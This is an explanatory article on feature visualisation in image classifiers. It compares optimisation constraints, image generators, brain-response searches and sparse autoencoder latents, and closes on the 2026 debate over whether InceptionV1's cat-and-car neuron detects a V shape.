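Moving a bright pixel along a dark row changes the phases but none of the magnitudes, so a search that holds the magnitudes fixed can still change where things appear. Fel and colleagues justify this choice with experiments suggesting that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The evidence is less one-sided than this suggests, since the title of one paper they cite, by Guyader and colleagues, calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process".

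MACO has half as many variables as the full Fourier method and needs no penalty coefficient λ. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the length of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, because the sum of the squared pixels is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes. Each of the search's 256 steps adds a little noise and feeds the network a random crop averaging about a quarter of the image. The gradients from these steps also indicate which areas mattered most, and Fel and colleagues use them to make the other areas of the finished image transparent.

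They compared 500 class visualisations per network using three measures. The plausibility score is the distance between an image's internal activations and those of photographs of the same class. FID, a standard measure of image realism, compares the whole set of synthesised images with a set of photographs. Lower is better for both. The transferability score is the percentage of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class, and the table gives its range over six classifiers.

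| Network | Plausibility: MACO / Fourier / pixels | FID: MACO / Fourier / pixels | Transferability: MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 / 1,866 | 231 / 250 / 247 | 64–96% / 25–61% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 / 1,920 | 242 / 258 / 269 | 48–84% / 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 / 1,933 | 313 / 318 / 346 | 82–97% / 20–64% |

MACO did best on every measure, though its lead in FID was small. It also did better than the Fourier method in a test of whether the images help people predict a network's responses.

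The fixed magnitudes may explain only part of MACO's advantage, because MACO and the Fourier method used different transformations. In a separate test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's transparency, crops and noise in turn. With only the fixed magnitudes left, MACO had a plausibility score of 707 and an FID of 325. The Fourier method without transformations had a slightly worse plausibility score (736) and a slightly better FID (313). Most of MACO's advantage in this test seems to come from combining the fixed magnitudes with the crops and noise.

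### Matching real activations: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximising the activation of the class or unit. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For an intermediate unit, the references are the image patches that activate it most.

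VITAL compares the activations of the synthesised image with those of the reference images one channel at a time, ignoring position. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1, 9 and 3 at four places in the synthesised image. VITAL sorts the channel's activations in each reference image and averages them rank by rank, giving, say, 0, 1, 2 and 8. It then matches these averages to the synthesised image's activations by rank, so the smallest activation gets the smallest target. The targets for the four places are 2, 0, 8 and 1, and the loss is the mean squared difference, (9 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 3.75. If the image repeated one motif everywhere and the activations were all 9, the loss would be 48.75. This higher loss discourages the repetition common in other visualisations.

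The full loss adds small penalties for total variation and length, and the search shifts the image randomly at each step. For intermediate units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit. For example, grass in photographs of birds may activate many channels without contributing to a unit that detects beaks.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether the visualised network and CLIP, which was not used to make the images, assign them to the intended class. The figures below are the percentages of images that each network classified correctly.

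| Images | ResNet50, own network | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own network | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

VITAL's lead is very large, and participants in a 58-person study also found its images easier to interpret. It takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23–28 seconds for MACO. An image for an intermediate unit takes VITAL two to three minutes. It still fails on some classes. Complex scenes such as an ambulance came out poorly, and on another vision transformer, ViT-L-32, the scorpion and water snake were not clearly visible.

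MACO's scores here are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, whereas Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 recognised only 29.4% of the MACO images made from ResNet50. The two groups used different image sizes, and size clearly affects the score, since ResNet50's fell to 2.1% at 1,024 pixels. Another possible reason is that MACO optimises the image using only crops, so the network can respond as intended to the crops without recognising the whole image.

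Görgün and colleagues also compared visualisations of 90 intermediate units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On average, the MACO and Fourier images activated the units less than those photographs did, while VITAL's images activated them slightly more. Oddly, the two methods designed to maximise activation did worse than the one that isn't. This suggests that their constraints and transformations greatly reduce activation, or that the searches stopped too early.

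### Vision transformers and diffusion models

Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier method and random transformations with all four of their networks. Images for "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" were recognisable for every network, but the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, produced more abstract and diffuse images than the convolutional networks. They attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. Another possible explanation is that the optimisation works badly on transformers, which would fit the excess of high frequencies that Fel and colleagues measured. Inspecting the images by eye is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

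The choice of unit seems to matter at least as much as the constraint. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found the six neurons that contributed most to each prediction. They used MACO to synthesise an image that activated those six neurons together, and checked whether the classifier gave this image the same class as the photograph. It did in 92% of cases for ResNet-50, 11% for a vision transformer, and 8% for another vision transformer, trained without labels by a method called DINO.

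With sparse autoencoder latents as targets instead of neurons, these two figures rose to 99% and 89%. MACO was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the failure with neurons. A likely reason is that a transformer spreads the information about a class over many neurons, so six of them don't capture it. For the convolutional networks, latents did slightly to considerably worse than neurons, and in one case the figure fell from 79% to 48%.

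The older constraints are also used with image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises sparse autoencoder latents in a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. The search adjusts the compressed image that the model operates on, rather than the pixels. Because this compressed image preserves much of the original's spatial layout, total variation and random shifts, rotations and scalings still work on it. The method also needs two extra penalties, because the search can otherwise leave the range of values that the model's decoder can turn into a proper image.

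### Adversarially trained networks

Changing the network can make most of these constraints unnecessary. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ to minimise the loss on the worst small change to each training image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its label, L the classification error and δ a change no larger than ε. At each training step, an inner search looks for the change that most increases the error, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly.

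Engstrom et al. and Santurkar et al. reported in 2019 that simple gradient ascent on adversarially trained networks produces recognisable objects with little regularisation. Fel et al. cite both papers for the observation that high-frequency patterns are less common in such networks. This is probably because adversarial training penalises sensitivity to many tiny pixel shifts, the same sensitivity that lets noise strongly activate an ordinary network. In a linear unit with weights wᵢ, shifting each input by ε can change the activation by as much as ε Σ|wᵢ|, so many tiny weights can add up to a large effect. Adversarial training discourages this, so gradient ascent has to make visible changes to the image to raise the activation substantially.

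The disadvantage is that the images show what the adversarially trained network responds to, so they are only indirect evidence about an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier's units may respond to different things, including the fine patterns that adversarial training removes.

### Does the constraint supply the structure?

A viewer may attribute to the network something that came from the constraint. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to dataset search, with trained image generators close to dataset search. Stronger constraints produce more realistic images, but those images are also more likely to include things that only appear alongside what the unit detects.

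This objection has a fairly good answer for the weaker constraints. Total variation, random shifts and MACO's magnitudes are the same for every unit, so if one search produces a ladybird and another, with the same settings and starting point, produces a pineapple, the difference must come from the network. The constraint may account for what the images have in common, such as softness or contrast, but it contains no information about either object. Images optimised for adversarially trained networks support this answer, because they contain recognisable objects even when the constraints are minimal.

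This answer doesn't work for VITAL, because its reference photographs change with the target. Suppose a classifier recognises dumbbells by their metal weights alone, but most of the reference photographs also show an arm. The arm activates channels in the earlier layers, so matching those activations tends to put an arm in the synthesised image. A viewer would then wrongly conclude that the network relies on arms. VITAL's high score with CLIP doesn't rule out this error, because an image assembled to resemble 50 photographs of a class should be recognisable whatever features the network uses.

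The relevance scores are meant to prevent this. When Görgün and colleagues applied them to the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, little remained in the image except the cap and the colour of its spore print. But they normally leave the scores out for classes because people find whole objects easier to understand, and they acknowledge that this makes the image less faithful to how the network recognises the class. The scores also come from an attribution method, so any errors in that method carry over to the visualisation.

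A constraint can also exclude patterns that the network responds to. Fel and colleagues warn that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score worse on their own measures. For example, an image of a fine, regular grid needs most of its energy at a few frequencies, which MACO doesn't allow, even if the unit responds to such a grid. It therefore helps to repeat the search with a different kind of constraint and compare the activations as well as the images. A pattern that appears under both constraints is more likely to come from the network, and a large difference in activation suggests that one constraint has excluded something the unit responds to.

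## Using a trained image generator as the constraint

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. If the generator was trained on photographs and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels, it can only find images the generator can produce. This excludes most static, but it can also exclude the image that the unit responds to most strongly.

### Searching over codes

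With G for the generator and z for the code, the search becomes

z* = arg max over z of [ f(G(z)) − λR(z) ]

where R is now a penalty on the code. As with a deep image prior, the gradient passes back through the image into the generator. Here, though, the generator's weights stay fixed too, and only the code changes.

Suppose a unit takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its activation is 3x₁ − x₂. The activation is highest for the image (1, 0), where it is 3. Suppose also that a generator takes a single number z as its code and has learned to produce only pairs of equal pixels, so G(z) = (z, z). The gradient of the activation with respect to z is 3 − 1 = 2, so the search raises z until the image is (1, 1), with an activation of 2. Fourier coefficients can express every image, but this generator cannot produce (1, 0). The result is also misleading, because the second pixel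 is bright even though brightness there lowers the activation.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to reverse part of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet's first fully connected layer reduces a photograph to 4,096 activations, and a generator learned to reconstruct the photograph from them. It was trained to match the photograph's pixels and its activations inside CaffeNet, and to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. A generator trained against a second network in this way is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

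The generator can still produce a poor image if its code is unlike those computed from real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore slightly penalised the code's magnitude (λ = 0.005) and kept each of its numbers between zero and a ceiling based on the values it takes for real photographs. The ceiling improved the images substantially. Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers produced whole objects. Each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so nothing in the code controls how many robins, for example, appear in the picture.

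The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, partly because Nguyen and colleagues picked the search settings that gave the best-looking results. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit.

The same generator also worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place, although the generator had been trained only on ImageNet. It did worse on GoogLeNet and worse still on a 50-layer ResNet. This may be because these networks differ from CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, if one network produces a blurrier picture than another, that is weak evidence that it has learned less.

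### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Searches from different starting codes tended to end at the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they nearly always produced a close-up of one plant against a green background, while photographs of cardoons vary much more. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) replaced the search for the single best image with approximate random sampling from the images that fit the target.

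Let p(x) be the probability of x as an image of any kind, and p(y|x) the probability that the classifier gives to the target class y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the class is proportional to p(x)p(y|x). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the gradient splits into two parts. Adding noise gives the rule

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(y|x) + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term is a step towards more probable images, whatever they show. The ε₂ term is a step towards images that the classifier assigns to the target. The last term is random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which keeps the search from settling on one picture.

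Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove added noise, can approximate the gradient of log p(x). If R(x) is the denoised version of x, then R(x) − x is roughly σ²∇log p(x), where σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, so it points towards more probable images. For example, if an "image" is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, then ∇log p(x) = −x. With a noise variance of 0.01, the best denoiser returns x/1.01. Given x = 2, it returns about 1.98, a change of about −0.02, which matches 0.01 × (−2).

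Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of the three multipliers.

| Method | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | Assumption about what is probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Squared-length penalty on pixels | λ | 1 | 0 | Pixels are normally distributed around zero |
| 2016 search over codes | λ | 1 | 0 | Codes are normally distributed around zero |
| Best Plug and Play version | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ | Learned from codes of photographs |

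In the second row, the gradient of log p(x) is proportional to −x, so the rule shrinks the pixel values slightly and then adds the target's gradient. The two-input search in the earlier table works the same way, halving the input and adding (0.3, 0.4) at each step. Blurring fits the rule less well because it replaces the current image with a blurred copy and has no explicit p(x).

For the last two rows, the rule applies to the code z, and the classifier receives G(z). Nguyen and colleagues first tried a denoiser for pixels, which modelled photographs badly and moved slowly between images. A separate denoiser for codes gave pictures much like those of the 2016 method. The best results came from using the generator and CaffeNet together as the denoiser, which turns a code into an image and back into a code. The generated cardoons now varied in number, angle and setting. Raising ε₁ too far produced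 generic images instead of cardoons.

The theory fits the best version only loosely. In exact sampling of this kind, a gradient multiplier of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of √2, but the best version used a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷. This makes the method closer to gradient ascent with a learned penalty, so the variety of its images is not a reliable measure of the variety that the classifier accepts.

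### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with its weights fixed, and optimises a soft prompt, which is a set of trainable numbers that replaces the written prompt. The gradient passes from the classifier back through the diffusion model to those numbers. The objective is an internal unit's activation or, for a class, the logarithm of its softmax probability, as in the sampling rule.

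Zhou and colleagues argue, however, that going from images to prompts inevitably loses information, and that for units inside a network the loss can make the method useless. That seems plausible for a unit that detects a curve at a certain angle, because a text-to-image model has little reason to represent such a curve precisely in its prompts. Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative, EnergyDPS, and describe its visualisations as lossless.

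A diffusion model can be guided without a prompt by adding the gradient of a unit's activation at each denoising step. This gradient acts as the ε₂ term. The denoising step itself moves the image towards more probable images, like the ε₁ term, and many samplers add fresh noise, like the ε₃ term. The strength of the gradient sets the balance between realism and activation.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* visualises the sparse autoencoder latents of a diffusion model. It first finds the denoising steps at which a latent is active and selects one. It then takes an image that the model generated while the latent was artificially amplified, adds the amount of noise appropriate to that step, and follows the gradient of the latent's activation. Starting from this image makes a readable result more likely, but parts of the image may remain in the result because nothing in the objective removes them.

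### What comes from the generator?

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their realistic images reflected the units or the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. They altered the copies by cutting each image into quarters and shuffling them for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They used the same generator throughout. Optimising for the altered-class units produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while optimising for the ordinary-class units often produced whole, sharp objects in natural colours.

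A second test concerned classes whose visualisations did not show a whole object. The school bus, for example, appeared off to one side. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the bus in a standard view. When Nguyen and colleagues moved those photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, the new unit's images showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. They did the same for four other classes, including "tabby cat" and "cup", and the generator produced standard views for those too.

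These tests rule out the simplest worry, that the generator makes everything look like a tidy photograph. But they concern broad properties of the picture, judged by eye, and all the retrained networks had CaffeNet's architecture. They don't show whether a particular detail, such as the grass around a bird, came from the unit. The later Plug and Play work was also limited by what the generator had learned. It produced images of alleys and hotel rooms, which were not among its training classes, but failed on "people" and "giraffe" when a captioning network supplied the target.

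A more direct test is to visualise the same unit with two different generators. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) compared the 2016 generator, which they call DeePSim, with BigGAN, a later GAN that generates convincing objects from a 256-number code. BigGAN's images were much closer to ImageNet photographs, with an FID of 10 against 197 for DeePSim. But DeePSim reproduced given photographs much more faithfully when they searched for codes to match them, while BigGAN tended to generate an object whatever the photograph showed.

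They then ran ten searches per generator for images that strongly activate units in artificial image classifiers. DeePSim reached higher activations than the more realistic generator in every layer they tested, including the final layer, whose units represent object classes. The result was the same with gradient ascent and with a search that didn't use gradients.

### Neurons in the visual cortex

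Wang and Ponce mainly studied living neurons, which provide no gradient. A search over codes can work from a neuron's spike counts alone, and the short code helps because it has far fewer numbers to adjust than an image has pixels.

They used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which works as follows.

1. Draw a set of codes at random around a central code.
2. Generate the images and show them to the animal.
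3. Score each code by the neuron's firing rate.
4. Move the centre towards the codes with the highest scores, and adjust how widely the next set spreads in each direction.
5. Repeat until the firing rate levels off.

Wang and Ponce implanted electrodes in two macaques at three stages of the visual pathway, from earliest to latest: V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT). Most recordings picked up several neighbouring neurons together. In each session they selected one recording site and ran a search with each generator at the same time. They mixed the images from the two searches so that changes in the animal's attention or in recording quality affected both. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the score was the firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Sessions ran for 10 to 60 rounds, and 154 of the 170 were stable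 and long enough to keep.

They counted a search as successful if the firing rate in its best two consecutive rounds was significantly higher than in the first two (p < 0.01).

| Area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Comparing the best rounds with the first makes chance successes more likely than the threshold suggests, but chance can't explain the gap in V1 and V4. BigGAN's first images excited neurons more than DeePSim's in all three areas, but DeePSim overtook it within a few rounds in V1 and V4. In PIT, when both searches succeeded, they ended at practically the same firing rate. In the artificial networks, by contrast, DeePSim did better even in the final layer.

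At one PIT site, DeePSim produced an image of a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass with a similar curve in its neck. The firing rates for the two images were not significantly different. The DeePSim image suggests that the curve was enough to drive the site, which a researcher using only BigGAN might have called a bird detector.

Wang and Ponce conclude that many PIT neurons respond to local patterns that both generators can draw, rather than to whole objects. Their measurements support this only weakly. Pairs of images from the same site averaged 0.414 on a similarity scale computed by an artificial network, against 0.397 for pairs from different sites. The timing of the responses also complicates the conclusion. In PIT, DeePSim's images drove the stronger response until about 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's did from 110 milliseconds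 onwards, so the responses were equal only on average. The two generators also differ in architecture, training and code, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

In follow-up sessions, which included two more macaques, they checked whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak. They moved the final code both ways along each of 10 to 20 directions and measured the response. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected the firing rate gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady slope. After unsuccessful searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. Many successful searches therefore ended near a local maximum, at least among images that BigGAN can generate.

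Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, obtained a gradient by replacing the brain with a model of it. They showed people film clips in an fMRI scanner and fitted a linear model that predicts the response at each point in the visual cortex from about 78,000 activations in Inception V3, an image classifier. The fitted weights act as an extra layer of the classifier, so ordinary gradient ascent can change an image to increase a predicted response. The search ran for 2,500 steps with Fourier variables and random transformations, but without a generator. It needed no one in the scanner, whereas Wang and Ponce had to show an animal every image they scored. Because an image might raise the model's prediction without raising the brain's response, Shinkle and Lescroart then showed the images to people in the scanner.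 In four of five brain regions, the images made for that region produced a stronger response than images made for the others. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and in one, a face-selective area, for the other. Images made from the average predictions for four people also raised responses in the targeted regions of four new participants, significantly so in three of the five regions.

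## Units that respond to several different things

A synthesised image shows one pattern that activates a unit. If the unit also responds strongly to a very different pattern, the image does not show it.

### Two peaks and a blend

Suppose a unit has two inputs and the search keeps the input at length 1, so every permitted input is a point on a circle. The unit's activation is

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 3x₂ − x₁)

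x₁ can stand for the amount of cat in an image and x₂ for the amount of car. The first term rises with cat and falls with car, the second does the reverse, and a term that would be negative is set to zero.

This unit has two equally high peaks of 3.16, at (0.95, −0.32) for cats and (−0.32, 0.95) for cars. A lower peak of 2.83 lies between them at (0.71, 0.71), where the input is an equal blend of the two. At (1, 0) the gradient is (3, −1), which leads to the cat peak. At (0.8, 0.6) both terms are active and the gradient is (2, 2), which leads to the blend, although the peaks further round the circle on either side are higher.

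| Terms active at the start | Share of the circle | Where the search ends | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 35% | (0.95, −0.32) | 3.16 |
| Car only | 35% | (−0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 |
| Both | 15% | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 |
| Neither | 15% | Where it started | 0 |

Keeping only the best of several results, as Erhan and colleagues did, would show a cat or a car here but never both. Averaging the results can be worse, because the average of the two high peaks, rescaled to length 1, is exactly the blend. Displaying the results of nine random starts would miss the car peak only about 2% of the time, but this figure depends on the share of starting points that lead to that peak. If only 5% did, nine starts would miss it 63% of the time.

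### Finding the other peaks

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used photographs to choose the starting points. They recorded a late layer's activations for each training image of a class, compressed these to two dimensions and grouped the images into clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started a separate search from each blurry average. For the class "grocery store", some searches produced rows of produce and others a shopfront seen from the street. The method can only find variants that appear in the photographs, and the layout and colours of the average may persist in the result.

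*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and penalises them for resembling each other:

maximise Σ f(xₐ) − μ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The first sum runs over the images and the second over pairs of images. G lists how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places in an image, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. We can apply this to the circle with two inputs, comparing the inputs themselves instead of G and setting μ to 1. If both inputs sit at the cat peak, the total is 3.16 + 3.16 − 1 = 5.32. If one sits at each high peak, the total is 3.16 + 3.16 + 0.6 = 6.92, because the cosine between the peaks is −0.6.

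However, the penalty also pushes the two inputs further apart than the unit's peaks. The peaks are 127 degrees apart, but the total is highest when the inputs are about 147 degrees apart, where each activation has fallen slightly, to 3.11. *Feature Visualization* reports the same problem in real images, where the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

The method still corrected at least one plausible misreading of a unit. A single search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, but some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly responded to the texture of fur. Photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

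Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, needed more control because units in CLIP respond to very different kinds of image. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to drawings of Spider-Man. Their faceted visualisation lets the researcher ask for a particular kind of image, such as a face or a piece of text. They first trained a linear classifier to separate images of that kind from other images, using the activations g(x) of an earlier layer. With w for the classifier's weights, the objective is

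f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose g(x) is (2, 5), the gradient of f is (3, 0) and w is (1, 1). The second term is then 6, all of it from the first entry. The second entry may be typical of faces, but it doesn't affect the unit, so the search gains nothing by increasing it. The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the facet first. A researcher who never tries "text" may not discover that the unit can read.

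### Directions and sparse autoencoder latents

A shopfront and a shelf of vegetables are two views of one thing. When a unit responds to things that seem unrelated, researchers call it polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that polysemanticity is only an observation. Superposition is one explanation for it, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

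For example, suppose a layer of two neurons represents a cat as (1, 0), a ball as (0, 1) and a car as (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron is active for both cats and cars, and no amount of searching will turn it into a detector of one or the other. But a new unit with the activation

h = max(0, 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ − 0.8)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two neurons' activations, takes a value of about 0.2 for a car and 0 for a cat or a ball. It fails if a cat and a ball appear together, since their sum, (1, 1), gives about 0.6 and looks like a very strong car. The arrangement works well only if such coincidences are rare.

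A sparse autoencoder learns many units of this kind from the layer's activations, z:

h = max(0, Wz + b), ẑ = Dh + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the squared distance between z and its reconstruction ẑ, plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of h. The penalty keeps most entries of h at zero for any one input. Each entry is called a latent, and a researcher can visualise it with the usual gradient ascent, passing the gradient back through W and into the original network. Because a latent is usually zero, starting from random noise may give no gradient, as in the last row of the table for the circle. The researcher can avoid this by maximising the sum inside the brackets, before negative values are set to zero.

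Most of this work began with language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted latents from a small one-layer language model. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, then applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. Researchers had already closely studied the network's curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Among the latents, Gorton found additional curve detectors that had no counterpart among the neurons, so visualising every neuron in the layer would not have revealed them. Gorton also found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret contributed to interpretable latents.

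By 2025, latents were a common target of feature visualisation. *SALVE*, for example, synthesises images for latents and also maps where in a photograph each latent is active, which provides a check on the synthesised image. Directions can also be combined. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) optimised an image's pixels until the 384 numbers computed from it by DINOv3, a vision transformer, pointed in a chosen direction. Adding a direction for corn kernels to one for triumphal arches produced an image of an arch made of corn.

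Another remedy is to split a neuron according to what drives it. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) traced which lower-layer units had driven a neuron's response to each of its most activating photographs, then grouped the photographs by those units. Each group defines a "virtual" neuron with its own circuit, so cats and cars are separated if different lower-layer units drive the neuron's response to each.

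Latents may not always be better targets than neurons. Yamauchi and colleagues found them better only for vision transformers. A neuron also needs splitting only if the things it responds to are unrelated, and researchers have recently disputed that this is true of the best-known example.

### The cat-and-car neuron

One example is InceptionV1 unit 4e:55, which is channel 55 in the layer mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* showed in 2017 that simple optimisation gave an incomplete picture of this unit, while a varied batch of optimised images contained two types of animal face and car bodies. The unit became famous in 2020, when *Zoom In* described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

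*Zoom In* rejected the possibility that the neuron was responding to some subtle feature shared by cats and cars. The main evidence was that the synthesised images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, as if the neuron combined three detectors. Three years later, Bricken and colleagues cited the neuron as part of their case for studying latents instead of neurons.

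Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now rejects this reading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its standard examples of polysemantic units. On the new reading, cats' faces and car fronts share a V shape.

In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata on how the idea came about. Cammarata opened a grid of cat and car images, seen hundreds of times already, and for the first time spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might have in common, and noticed the V shape almost at once.

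The technology journalist 高允毅 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes two further tests. The first used a new kind of synthesis, with the regularisation tuned to keep the search on the path along which real images activate the network. This was meant to remove details that an ordinary search adds on its way to an extreme activation. The second looked for whatever suppresses the unit most. Pointed fox faces, flames, car noses and a V-shaped jet of water from a fireboat excited the unit, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

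It is also worth examining what suppresses a unit, which a search for the maximum does not show. A researcher can synthesise an image that suppresses the unit by reversing the sign of the objective, though in a network that sets negative activations to zero, the target has to be the value before that step. If the unit were simply a cat detector joined to a car detector, there would be no particular reason for round things to lower its activation. Wheels are especially hard to reconcile with that explanation, since they are parts of cars.

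Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The response to pool tables is evidence against the earlier interpretation of the unit as a detector of cats and cars. The other two examples are less informative, because such a detector wouldn't respond to them either.

#### What about the whiskers?

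The new reading does not yet account for the whiskers and fur in the synthesised images. 高允毅's explanation is that ImageNet has a great many pictures of cats and dogs, so a search for the highest activation picks up their features as a shortcut. This explanation is incomplete, because gradient ascent adds whiskers only when they raise the activation or when the constraints favour them, and the usual constraints don't favour whiskers. Whiskers probably do excite the unit somewhat, even if a V shape excites it more.

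Cammarata's claim was stronger at first. 高允毅 quotes a statement that the neuron doesn't recognise cats or cars at all. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. The revised claim is easier to reconcile with the whiskers and narrows the disagreement with *Zoom In*, which was right that the unit responds to cats and cars. If the V-shape explanation is correct, though, *Zoom In* was wrong that they have nothing relevant in common.

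Varying the shape and the object independently can separate the remaining possibilities. If only the V matters, a bare V should activate the unit about as strongly as a pointed cat's face does, and a round-faced cat should not activate it. If the unit also responds to cats, adding whiskers to the same V should raise the activation. Generated images suit this test better than photographs because pointed faces in photographs tend to have whiskers.

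#### How much can one description cover?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doubts that it changes much. His two main objections are that the essay is too loose about what counts as having one meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

The first objection applies to 4e:55, because somebody who has already thought of "V shape" can find one in a great many photographs. The description is useful only if it also rules some photographs out, so the unit's response to round objects matters more than its response to another pointed one. An observer can also make the opposite mistake, because whether a unit looks like a mixture depends partly on which concepts the observer has. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines someone with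 no concept of entropy studying an entropy detector. The detector's reading rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the observer concludes that it must be polysemantic.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. A good account of the neuron's strongest activations can leave out weaker ones, or a role that the neuron plays only in combination with others. The problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the V.

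Cammarata presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. HeadTopics also reports that academics warn the essay's findings have not been peer reviewed. The evidence for the V shape is therefore suggestive, and better than the evidence for an arbitrary mixture, but it does not yet settle the question.

#### Dogs, cars and a smaller network

The essay also revisits the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car-detecting unit appeared to feed its signal into several dog-detecting units in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated units to recover it later. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads the combination of those units.

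According to 高允毅, Cammarata's team used automated agents to trace gradients through this circuit and cut connections one at a time. They concluded that the supposed dog units detect an object, such as a dog or a car, that faces the camera head-on and has matching left and right sides. In this real-network example of the two-peak problem, the synthesised images had shown only dogs because the training set contained far more dogs than cars, and once the search had started towards a dog, it stayed there. thezvi quotes the essay's count of more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

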